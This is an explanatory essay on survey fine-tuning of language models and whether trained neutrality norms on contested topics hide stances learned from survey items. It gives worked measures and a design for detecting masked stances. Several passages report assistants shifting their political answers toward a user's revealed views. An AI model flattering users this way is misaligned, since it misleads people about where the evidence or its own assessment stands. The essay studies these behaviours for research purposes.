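# Do assistant neutrality norms hide opinions learned from survey fine-tuning?

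## Survey fine-tuning, free writing and the gap between them

Survey fine-tuning is further training of a language model on survey questions with fixed answer options, to make it give chosen answers or match how a particular group of people answered. Public opinion researchers hope to use such models to pilot-test questionnaires before paying for a real poll, and the method works fairly well on survey questions. Its effect on the rest of a model's behaviour is less clear. After the training, a model can reliably pick one side of a contested survey question and still write a balanced essay when a user asks about the same question in ordinary words.

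### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, given all the text before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, on an enormous body of text until those predictions are good. The result is a base model, which has had no assistant training and continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening lines of an angry letter to a newspaper, a base model will most likely continue the letter in the same angry tone.

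Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good replies and train the model to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and further training shifts the assistant toward replies that score well. Direct preference optimization has the same goal but trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without the second model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe the intended effect of post-training as a narrowing that makes the responses developers want more likely and the alternatives less likely. Post-training also teaches the assistant to be guarded on contested topics, which the next section discusses.

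The narrowing appears when models have to represent a varied public. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained counterparts on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. In one condition, the models answered as interviewees in their own words, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The base models came closer to the real spread of American opinion in every comparison, while the post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by shared word pairs. When asked directly for the percentages instead, the post-trained models were generally more accurate. So a model's free answers can differ from its estimates of public opinion even before survey fine-tuning.

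Survey fine-tuning can start from a base model or from an assistant, and the field's terminology often makes it unclear which was used. The starting model, meaning the model just before survey fine-tuning, is usually already an assistant, but some papers still call it the "base model". *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses the term for Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which has had full assistant training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses it for four instruction-tuned models. The distinction matters because an assistant carries its trained habits of balance and refusal into survey fine-tuning, whereas a true base model has had no such training.

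### One survey item, step by step

Most of this work draws on OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, Pew's recurring survey of US adults, along with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. Jo uses one of these questions as an illustration. It is about what priority the respondent would give to more federal spending on education for the sake of future generations. The table compares the human answers with those of an invented model that has not yet had survey training.

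| Option | Human share | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| A. A top priority | 53.8% | 90% |
| B. An important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 8% |
| C. A lower priority | 8.2% | 1% |
| D. Should not be done | 3.9% | 1% |

The prompt contains the question and the lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:", but not the human shares. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Santurkar and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the four letters so that they sum to one, and treat the result as the model's opinion distribution on the question.

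Training then needs a number that falls as the model's distribution approaches the human one. Jo uses cross-entropy. For a single question, with $P(v)$ as the human share for letter $v$ and $Q(v)$ as the model's probability for it, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log Q(v).$$

With natural logarithms, the invented model has a loss of 1.47, slightly worse than the 1.39 of a model that gave every letter 25%. The loss rises steeply when the model gives little probability to an option that many people chose, and here a third of the public chose B while the invented model gives it 8%. The lowest possible loss for this item is 1.03, reached only when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Training goes through the items many times, adjusting the weights slightly each time to lower the loss. Some researchers instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy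 minus its fixed minimum for each item, so the same probabilities are best under both.

Researchers mostly report fit with a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of positions they move. For ordered options, it can be calculated by adding up the answers cumulatively from the first option, taking the gap between the human and model totals at each position, and summing the gaps. For the invented model these are 0.36, 0.10 and 0.03, which sum to 0.49. Dividing by three, the largest number of positions an answer can move, gives a distance of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that guesses 25% everywhere scores 0.29, which is worse, although its cross-entropy was lower. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey options have an order.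 If the whole public answered "a top priority", a model that put all its weight on option B would be closer to the truth than one that put it all on D, but measures that ignore the order would score the two alike.

The training target can also be a single answer letter instead of the share of people who chose each answer. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on individual respondents' answers, one question at a time. Dierking and colleagues marked the same side of a cultural value as correct on every training question, and their models soon chose that side on nearly all the held-out questions. By contrast, a model that matches a divided public will divide its answers too.

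Each version computes the loss only on the survey answer, never on written arguments. But the training changes a network that also writes essays. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones that remain active whatever the user asks for. We therefore cannot tell from the loss function alone whether or how the training will change the model's essays.

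### How well it works on surveys

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four true base models to predict how different groups answer survey questions. The training data contains 3,229 Pew questions from surveys that OpinionQA does not cover, with the answers of 22 groups, among them Southerners, atheists and people with incomes under $30,000. Each prompt names the group whose answers the model has to predict. Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs with its own respondents and methods. The Pew training questions and the General Social Survey questions make up their dataset, SubPOP.

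They report Wasserstein distances 32 to 46% lower than the best baselines on OpinionQA, and 39 to 42% lower on the General Social Survey. The baselines were prompts that describe the group, prompts with worked examples, and a system that pools several models fine-tuned on the writing of different communities. If the best baseline is chosen separately for each model, the distances they list give reductions of 32 to 40% on OpinionQA and 34 to 42% on the General Social Survey. The top of the reported OpinionQA range therefore seems a little high, though the improvement is substantial either way.

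A percentage improvement can look large when the baseline is poor, as it was here. Before training, the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, had a distance of 0.173 from human responses on OpinionQA when prompted with a group's description, barely better than the 0.178 from guessing equally among the options. Training reduced the distance to 0.106. The practical floor is 0.031, the distance found by resampling the same human respondents, so fine-tuning closed nearly half the gap between prompting and that floor. It also closed about 43% of the gap, on average, for groups that never appeared in the training data, including every age group.

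Other surveys give a similar result. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on country-level answers to the World Values Survey. Training improved the fit for countries and questions outside the training set, and on a separate Pew survey of global attitudes. The models still did worse on new questions than on new countries. Shuffling the answer options only slightly reduced accuracy in the one model tested, which is evidence that it had not merely learned which letters tend to be popular. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by comparing how often two answers from a model match with how often two answers from people match. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the models' typical match rate was within 10% of the human rate for every combination of four models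 and three surveys.

Survey fine-tuning works about as well on assistants as on base models. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than guessing, because it put most of its probability on a single letter such as A. After Suh and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on the same data, the chat version reached 0.109, close to the base version's 0.106. The gap was larger on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121). Cao and colleagues found that the assistant version of Llama-3-8B was well behind its base counterpart before fine-tuning and slightly ahead afterwards. Post-training may change how a model discusses contested topics, but it does not stop survey fine-tuning from working on survey items.

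It is unclear how far the change extends beyond survey items. Jo trained on one topic at a time and found better fit on nearly all the others. Training on questions about politics, for example, improved predictions about trust in institutions. Jo also trained a separate model on OpinionQA questions from all topics together, and it did worse than before on almost all of 15 randomly chosen topics from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with lettered answers. Perhaps the training had disturbed the model's use of answer letters in general. Cao and colleagues call their models highly specialised and leave open whether the training would change the views a model expresses in general-purpose use.

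### A letter and an essay

In nearly all the successes of survey fine-tuning so far, the model answers by choosing a lettered option. Free writing is text that the model composes without being given answer options, such as an essay or a statement of opinion. Free writing and survey answers can be compared by stance, which is the side that a text or answer takes on a contested question, scored from −1 to +1, with 0 for no side.

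Suppose a town is arguing over whether to close its centre to private cars. A researcher fine-tunes an ordinary assistant on survey items until it picks "oppose" over "support" 95 times in 100. With opposition scored as −1 and support as +1, its average stance on the survey item is −0.9. The researcher then asks the same model for a short essay on whether the town should close its centre to cars. The essay gives one paragraph to cleaner air and safer streets and another to shopkeepers and residents who cannot walk far, then ends by saying that the answer depends on what the town values most. The essay's stance scores 0, and further essays score about the same.

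Only some experiments on real models show this pattern. Jo saw no discernible change in free answers after training on OpinionQA, but Dierking and colleagues found that values trained through multiple-choice questions carried over into free writing. Where the mismatch does appear, it has two competing explanations.

If masking is the explanation, the survey training gave the model a stance against the closure, and the essay is balanced because neutrality norms keep that stance out of free writing. These norms are the assistant's habits of presenting both sides, hedging, disclaiming opinions or declining to answer, which it learned in earlier post-training. If so, the same survey training would have produced a one-sided essay in a model without those habits.

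If the absence explanation is right, the survey training changed which option the model picks but gave it no stance to express in free writing. The essay would be balanced for that reason, and removing the neutrality norms would not reveal any opposition learned from the survey items.

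## How assistants are trained to stay balanced on contested topics

The masking explanation depends on habits of balance that developers train into an assistant before survey fine-tuning. These habits vary widely across assistants and topics, and the companies that write rules for them also allow one-sided writing when a user asks for it.

### The written rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On politics, the default is objectivity. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says ChatGPT should help users explore several perspectives on topics where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete, instead of giving them a single answer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, as long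 as the model promotes no agenda. Objectivity does not require balance on every question. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes an example from an earlier version of the Model Spec, in which the assistant answers "Do Black lives matter?" with an unequivocal yes.

Users can switch the default off. OpenAI explains that most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists both the objective point of view and the rule on presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion at user level in that earlier version, so an ordinary user can change how they apply. A user who asks for an essay against closing the town centre to cars should therefore get one.

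Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own written rules a constitution. OpenAI and Anthropic also test for political bias, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) summarises their methods. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives a model paired prompts that ask for opposing positions, then scores how evenly it treats them and how often it refuses. Anthropic's test relies on the assistant arguing either side when asked, and later sections use this behaviour to look for hidden stances.

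### From rules to weights

A written rule changes a model's weights only after developers turn it into training examples or scores. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations. For the question about the town centre, a developer that wants objectivity would supply a reply that covers air quality, safety, trade and access and leaves the decision to the reader. The number of demonstrations can be small. Timoneda cites research in which models learned to follow unfamiliar instructions from about 13,000 examples, and in another case from only 1,000. A few thousand balanced replies on well-known controversies may therefore be enough to make a model balanced on controversies the demonstrations didn't cover.

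To collect preference data in the procedure Timoneda describes, the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt, and human annotators rank them from best to worst using the developer's rules and their own judgment. If the rules discourage taking sides, annotators will rank a balanced answer about the town centre above a blunt "No". Training on those rankings makes balanced answers more likely. But annotators also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the same process teaches assistants to agree with whatever view the user has expressed. This tendency, known as sycophancy, makes assistants less neutral.

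Developers now also use language models instead of human annotators as graders, which lets them score far more answers. Timoneda warns that these graders have no complete written policy to follow, which puts the developer's rules at least one step further from the behaviour that training produces.

Developers can also enforce neutrality without changing a model's weights, by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or a filter that blocks or alters certain replies. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic has used system prompts to tell Claude to avoid subjective political questions. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a commercial assistant's neutral reply came from the weights, the system prompt or a filter. Researchers who do survey fine-tuning mostly download a model's weights and run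 it themselves, without the company's filters. At least part of the neutrality norm seems to be in the weights, because when Timoneda ran Google's Gemma 4 31B locally, it declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers about abortion.

### Why the opening words matter

Because a model predicts each token from all the text before it, the probability of a whole reply, made up of tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, to a prompt $x$ is

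$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The first few tokens of a response affect the probability of every later token. In both human writing and demonstrations, a text that begins with "No" usually goes on to defend that answer, while one that begins with "There are good arguments on both sides" usually lists them. A model trained on such text will tend to do the same.

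Suppose an assistant opens 95% of its replies to the town-centre question by saying there are two sides, and opens the other 5% with "Yes" or "No". Suppose it ends up taking a side in 2% of the first group and 97% of the second. The commitment rate, the share of all replies that take a side, is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 7%. If the two kinds of opening were equally common, the rate would be about 50%, with no change in how the model continues from either opening. Post-training could therefore make an assistant look neutral mainly by changing how its replies begin.

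These numbers are invented, and the pattern has exceptions, since a reply can describe both sides and still endorse one at the end. Very short replies have no room to do both. When Timoneda's scripted users asked a second time for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, 85% of the replies were five words or fewer, and most of those were just "Yes".

### The forms of a neutral reply

Two replies can both look neutral but need to be counted differently. Timoneda's classifier sorts answers into those that take a position, those that refuse, and those that assert a default. The table applies the classifier's rules to invented replies about the town centre. The last column gives the stance score, where −1 means full opposition to the closure.

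| Form | Invented reply | Timoneda's label | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I would rather not comment on local politics." | Refuses | 0 |
| Disclaimer | "As an AI, I have no personal view on this." | Refuses | 0 |
| Both-sides survey | "Supporters expect cleaner air. Shopkeepers fear for their trade." | Refuses | 0 |
| Balance as the assistant's own view | "Having weighed it up, I find the two cases equally strong." | Takes a position | 0 |
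| Hedged lean | "It is close, but I would probably keep the streets open." | Takes a position | Somewhat below 0 |
| Obvious default | "The sensible course is to keep the centre open to traffic." | Asserts a default | Well below 0 |

The classifier separates refusals from positions by whether the assistant presents a view as its own. A reply that sets out both sides and endorses neither is a refusal, however long and helpful it is, so the balanced essay in the town-centre example would count as one. An assistant that calls the two sides equally strong has taken a position but not a side, so the commitment rate can be lower than the share of answers that take a position.

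Asserted defaults contain no "I think", so a researcher who searches only for declared opinions could miss them. In Timoneda's study, they were rare on contested topics but common on climate change, where assistants usually stated the scientific consensus as fact.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, applied the classifier and agreed on 93.9% of answers. They saw each answer without the surrounding conversation, which made one-word replies hard to score. In many cases one model scored a bare "Yes" about Nazism as neutral and the other scored it as a defence of Nazism, so Timoneda rescored such replies in context.

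As a check, the two judges labelled 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model, which Timoneda had scored by hand from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They labelled 527 as refusals and disagreed about another 28. Timoneda had given 347 of these 555 answers the midpoint score of 5, 203 a score of 6 and five a score of 7. A score of 6 is equivalent to +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. So one human reader judged that more than a third of the answers set aside as refusals or disputes leaned slightly toward legality.

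### How often assistants decline to take a position

Timoneda's main experiment used 7,500 conversations with six assistants. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. For comparison, other users asked the question without revealing an identity. Each combination of assistant, topic and identity had 50 conversations. The table gives the share of answers that the judges classed as refusals. The first column covers only users who revealed nothing, and the others cover all conversations on the topic.

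| Assistant | Abortion, nothing revealed | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change | Nazism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 75% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16% | 0% |

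Both judges were also among the assistants tested, so Timoneda recalculated the results using each judge alone. No rate covering all conversations on these topics changed by more than eight percentage points.

Five of the six assistants almost never took a position on abortion when the user had revealed nothing. These include all three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma), which are the closest to the models researchers fine-tune on surveys. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, averaging 6.79 on the 0–10 scale, which corresponds to abortion being broadly legal with some limits. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated default of objectivity. Timoneda used OpenAI's API, so ChatGPT may behave differently, but the written rules are a poor guide to how a model will behave.

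The norms also depend on who is asking. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone but shifted toward the user's views, with averages ranging from 8.40 for strong liberals to 4.82 for strong conservatives. Its answers to strong conservatives mixed liberal, neutral and conservative positions, so a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee a high commitment rate.

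An assistant may stay neutral on a direct question and still lean elsewhere in the conversation. When asked directly about abortion, DeepSeek declined to take a position in about three-quarters of its answers. But its replies to the last of the user's earlier remarks averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Neutrality norms may therefore apply more strongly when a user asks for a verdict than in ordinary conversation on the same subject.

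As a control, Timoneda asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Every assistant moved toward the user's taste, and Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing ability. The result shows that these assistants can take sides, but not that they hold back a particular opinion on abortion, because a model that can agree with anyone may have no stance of its own.

The policy can also change between versions. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with conversations saved from Grok 3 five months earlier, using GPT-5.5 as the only judge. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its first answers, whatever the user's identity. Grok 4.3 did so in 34% of its first answers to strongly liberal users and no longer went along with their views as Grok 3 had. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so they look almost the same. An average stance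 near zero is therefore hard to interpret without the commitment rate.

### Different requests, different norms

The rates above come from questions about what should happen. Other types of request call for different kinds of reply, and an answer that is balanced for one type may fail for another. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior professionals from fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis about how they judge neutrality in replies about the news. The experts settled on a flowchart for first identifying the type of request and then applying a standard for that type.

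Their categories fit the town-centre dispute easily:

- **Factual:** a user who asks how many cars enter the centre each day needs an accurate answer. Treating strong and weak evidence as equal would itself break the standard.
- **Directed:** a user asks for the case against the closure. Writing it faithfully counts as neutral, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality.
- **Loaded:** a user asks why the council hates shopkeepers. The assistant should correct the premise without swinging too far the other way.
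- **Normative:** a user asks whether the town should close the centre. The reply should present the positions evenly and not steer the reader.
- **Open-ended:** a user asks what to make of the whole dispute. The assistant may say that the matter is complicated, but only if the reply contains real complexity and does not use the phrase to cover a one-sided answer.

On this view, whether a reply is neutral depends on the request as well as the reply itself, so an essay cannot be judged without its prompt. An assistant that follows the norm would present both sides when asked a normative question and argue for one side when told to. The standards describe what assistants should do, but a model's training may not match them.

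Small changes to a prompt can also weaken a refusal. For *MILLSTONE*, a test of how arguments in the prompt change a model's answers, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to choose between two positions on up to 107 controversial issues, using neutrally worded questions. Claude Opus 4 refused 37.8% of the time on legalising abortion, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 83.3% on gun control. Adding arguments to the prompt, even equal numbers for each side, drastically reduced its refusals. Without any arguments in the prompt, models gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of all model-issue pairs. Ordinary assistants can therefore be very consistent when choosing between two options, whether or not they would defend the same side in an essay.

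Fisher and colleagues had earlier divided neutral replies into four strategies. An assistant can refuse to answer, or it can avoid the question by offering related information. For example, if the user asks about the school budget, it might give the ages at which children attend school. It can also present all reasonable viewpoints, or give a biased answer and label the bias. Each strategy has a drawback. Refusal is clear and treats both sides alike, but it withholds information. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints can take a long time to read and can make weak positions seem more credible than they should.

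Fisher and colleagues' measurements are now mainly of historical interest. On general political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its replies, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling its bias in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies about universal human rights, a topic on which they thought a direct answer was more suitable. GPT-4o classified the replies, and human checkers agreed with it only 75% of the time on a small sample. Even so, GPT-4o behaved very differently from GPT-5.5, which readily answered on abortion and Catalonia, although the two studies used different questions.

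### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Some philosophers and political scientists argue that complete political neutrality cannot exist, and Fisher and colleagues agree. A moderate position is still a position, so the middle of the political spectrum is not neutral. Taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Language models add practical difficulties. People with their own biases write the training text and rank the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give some biased replies.

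An overview of reasonable views has the same problem, since someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A writer whose essay on the town centre weighs the interests of shopkeepers against those of cyclists but never mentions bus passengers has made a political choice, even if no sentence supports either side.

Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and treat their strategies as approximations that developers can choose between depending on the situation. Goldfarb and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the earlier study, likewise ask only whether a reply is approximately neutral, and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which replies qualify.

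That weaker standard seems workable. Two experts separately applied the flowchart to about 160 replies, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed less on whether the non-neutral replies leaned left, right or neither, scoring 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set. Agreement is harder with three categories than with two, but the automated judge was also slightly less reliable on mixed or unclear replies than on openly partisan ones. The weak leans that a partly masked stance might leave in an essay are therefore likely to be the hardest to score.

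## What masking and its rivals each predict

An average stance near zero could mean that neutrality norms mask the opinions a model learned from survey fine-tuning, or that the model learned none. To distinguish the two, researchers also need to measure how often each model's replies favor a side, and which side.

### The average stance and its two parts

Let $c$ be the commitment rate and $s$ the average stance of the replies that take a side. Every other reply scores 0, so the average stance of all replies is

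$$m = c \times s.$$

From here on, +1 means the side that the survey training favours, which in the town-centre example is opposition to the closure. If 40% of a model's essays take a side and those essays average +0.5, then $m$ is 0.20.

In Timoneda's example of what $m$ alone would miss, three assistants could all average exactly zero: one that refuses every question, one that always gives the same balanced answer, and one that agrees with whoever is asking. Questionnaire scores have the same problem. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents how far they agree with 62 statements. They varied the order and labels of the answers so that guessing, or always choosing the first option, would average out to the centre. They warn that a score near the centre may reflect moderate views, but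 may also come from a model that barely responds to the statements' content. Their smallest model scored just as a model that ignored the statements would have.

Survey fine-tuning may change $c$, $s$ or both. With 0 marking the starting model's values and 1 the fine-tuned model's, the change in $m$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$m_1-m_0=\frac{c_0+c_1}{2}\,(s_1-s_0)+\frac{s_0+s_1}{2}\,(c_1-c_0).$$

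The stance part is the average commitment rate times the change in stance, and the commitment part is the average stance times the change in commitment rate. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955 for questions such as how much of the gap between two groups' death rates comes from their different ages. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives her formula, which uses simple averages of the two groups' values as weights.

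Kitagawa also gave a version with a third part for the interaction between the two changes. Suppose commitment $c$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and stance $s$ from 0 to 0.8, so that $m$ rises by 0.48. In the three-part version, 0.08 comes from the change in stance alone, nothing from the change in commitment alone, and 0.40 from the two together. The two-part formula splits that 0.40 equally, so stance gets 0.28 and commitment 0.20. These two parts describe the change in $m$ but are not separate causes of it.

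### A worked example

In this invented example, every committed essay scores +1 or −1. Before training, 10% of a model's essays commit, split evenly between the sides, so $s$ and $m$ are both 0. Survey fine-tuning leaves the commitment rate at 10%, but 90% of the committed essays now take the trained side. Their average stance, $s$, is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average over all essays, $m$, is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, even though the model has learned a strong stance.

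A shift that small is hard to tell from chance. With $n$ essays from each model, the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of the chance error in it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_0+v_1}{n}},\qquad v=c-m^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance of a model's scores. For 100 essays per model this comes to 0.044, so the shift is about 1.8 standard errors, just below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. An experiment of this size would miss the stance more than half the time. To detect it four times in five, a researcher would need about 240 essays from each model.

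Now suppose 90% of the essays from both models commit, with the same split between the sides as before. The average moves from 0 to 0.72. The standard error rises to 0.113 because committed essays vary more than neutral ones, but the shift is now about 6.4 standard errors. Under absence, the shift would be zero at either commitment rate, since the training left $s$ at 0.

Ordinary neutral conditions are therefore poorly suited to detecting a masked stance. When the commitment rate is zero, as in Gemma's 900 answers on abortion, $s$ is undefined, and collecting more replies of the same kind would not help.

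The formula also assumes that uncommitted replies score exactly 0. If they average $r$ instead, then $m = cs + (1-c)r$. Suppose the neutral essays lean slightly toward the trained side and average +0.08. At a commitment rate of 10%, that lean would add about 0.07 to $m$, nearly as much as the whole shift in the example. This contribution cancels out if it is the same before and after training. But a partly masked stance might appear as a change in the lean. For example, an essay might give the shopkeepers the last paragraph or the better examples without ever taking their side.

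### Four hypotheses

Besides masking and absence, a third possibility is that survey fine-tuning weakens the assistant's neutrality norms without teaching it any stance, so that a lean it already had may begin to show. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data that contains no refusals can similarly disrupt the mechanism that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. But refusing a dangerous request differs from declining to take sides on traffic policy, so it remains a conjecture that survey fine-tuning weakens neutrality norms.

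Suppose that 70% of a model's committed essays take the trained side both before and after training, so its committed stance stays at 0.4. If the commitment rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6, $m$ rises from 0.04 to 0.24, a shift of 0.20 even though the model learned no stance from training. The whole shift falls in the commitment part of the split. With 100 essays per model, it is about 2.5 standard errors, which would look more convincing than the 1.8 from the model that had learned a stance. If the model had leaned against the trained side before training, the same rise in commitment would have lowered $m$, and training would have appeared to backfire.

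The remaining hypothesis, a weak stance with partial masking, is that the training moves the model a little toward the trained side and the neutrality norms keep some, but not most, of its essays neutral.

The table gives an invented example of each hypothesis. "Pressure on" means an ordinary request with the neutrality norms working. "Pressure off" means researchers have weakened the norms until both models commit to a side in 90% of their essays. Arrows run from the starting model to the fine-tuned one. The committed stance is the same with pressure on or off.

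| Hypothesis | Commitment rate, pressure on | Committed stance | Shift in $m$, pressure on | Shift in $m$, pressure off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 10% → 10% | 0 → 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Absence | 10% → 10% | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loosened norms | 10% → 60% | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Weak stance, partial masking | 40% → 40% | 0 → 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Zeros in the table could have several causes. The training may have changed only which answer letters the model chooses, as Jo suggests, or it may have taught the model how survey respondents answer without affecting what the assistant writes when speaking for itself.

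A weak stance is the easiest of the four to misidentify. With 100 essays per model, it produces a shift of about 1.4 standard errors with pressure on and 2.1 with pressure off, so a single small experiment could easily suggest that the stance is absent.

To tell whether training loosens the model's neutrality norms or teaches it a stance, researchers can also train two copies of the model, one to oppose the closure and one to support it. Both copies will move toward the leaning the model had before training if the training only loosens the norms, but they will move apart if it teaches a stance.

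### The two-by-two design

Measuring the two shifts in the table requires four groups of essays, because the starting model and the fine-tuned model each write with neutrality pressure on and with it off. The next table uses the same invented numbers to show each group's average stance under masking and under loosened norms.

| Essays from | Masking, pressure on | Masking, pressure off | Loosened norms, pressure on | Loosened norms, pressure off |
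|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

With the pressure off, the fine-tuned model's average rises from 0.08 to 0.72 under masking and from 0.24 to 0.36 under loosened norms. A researcher who tested only that model could easily take either rise as a hidden stance coming to light. Testing the starting model as well would show whether the survey training contributed to the rise. Under loosened norms, the starting model also averages 0.36 with the pressure off, so the lean predates the training.

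The shift with pressure off is evidence that the model learned a stance, and the difference between the two shifts is evidence that neutrality norms were hiding it. Masking predicts a difference of 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64, or about 5.3 standard errors with 100 essays in each group, while loosened norms predict −0.20. Both the shift and the difference are needed, because a model that learned a stance and expressed it openly would shift equally in both conditions, giving a difference of zero, just as under absence. For the weak stance, the difference is 0.15, less than one standard error, so an experiment of this size might find the stance but could not show that anything had masked it.

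The design works only if the method of turning off the pressure meets three conditions. First, it has to raise the commitment rate. If the rate stays at 10%, a result near zero is weak evidence that the model has no learned opinion. Second, it has to work about equally well on both models. Suppose the committed stance is 0.4 in both, but the method gets only 50% of the starting model's essays to commit and 90% of the fine-tuned model's. The averages are then 0.20 and 0.36, and a lean that existed before fine-tuning looks like one learned from it. Third, the method must not tell the model which side to take. Reporting the commitment rate for all four groups would reveal failures of the first two conditions but could miss a failure of the third, because a prompt that supplies a side can also produce high and equal commitment rates.

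### Why committed replies alone can mislead

Neutral replies dilute the average, but dropping them to compare $s$ directly could mislead. If training changes which replies are neutral, the two sets of committed essays are no longer comparable.

Suppose researchers ask each model for 100 essays on closing the town centre every day and 100 on closing it only on Sundays. Whenever either model commits, it opposes the daily closure and supports the Sunday one. The starting model commits in 10 essays on each question, so its $s$ is 0. After survey training, the model commits in 40 of the daily-closure essays and still in 10 of the Sunday ones, so $s$ is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6. The committed stance has risen even though the model's position on each question hasn't changed. The two-part formula also wrongly attributes 0.105 of the 0.15 shift in $m$ to stance.

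Averaging the two questions separately would solve this case. But the same problem can occur within one question, for instance if training makes the model more likely to take a side only in essays that happen to begin with the shopkeepers.

Medical researchers have this problem when a treatment affects who survives. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* gives the example of a trial that assigns people with severe knee arthritis to surgery or other care and measures their pain a year later. If surgery raises the risk of death, and some characteristic such as frailty affects both survival and pain, the survivors in the two groups will differ in that characteristic, so comparing their pain does not show the effect of surgery.

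*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* sorts patients into those who would survive with or without the treatment, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Essay requests can be sorted in the same way, into those that would get a committed reply from both models, only from the fine-tuned one, only from the starting one, or from neither. Only the first group allows a fair comparison of $s$. Researchers can put the same request to both models to see which group it belongs to, whereas they can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. But replies vary between attempts, so this only partly identifies the group.

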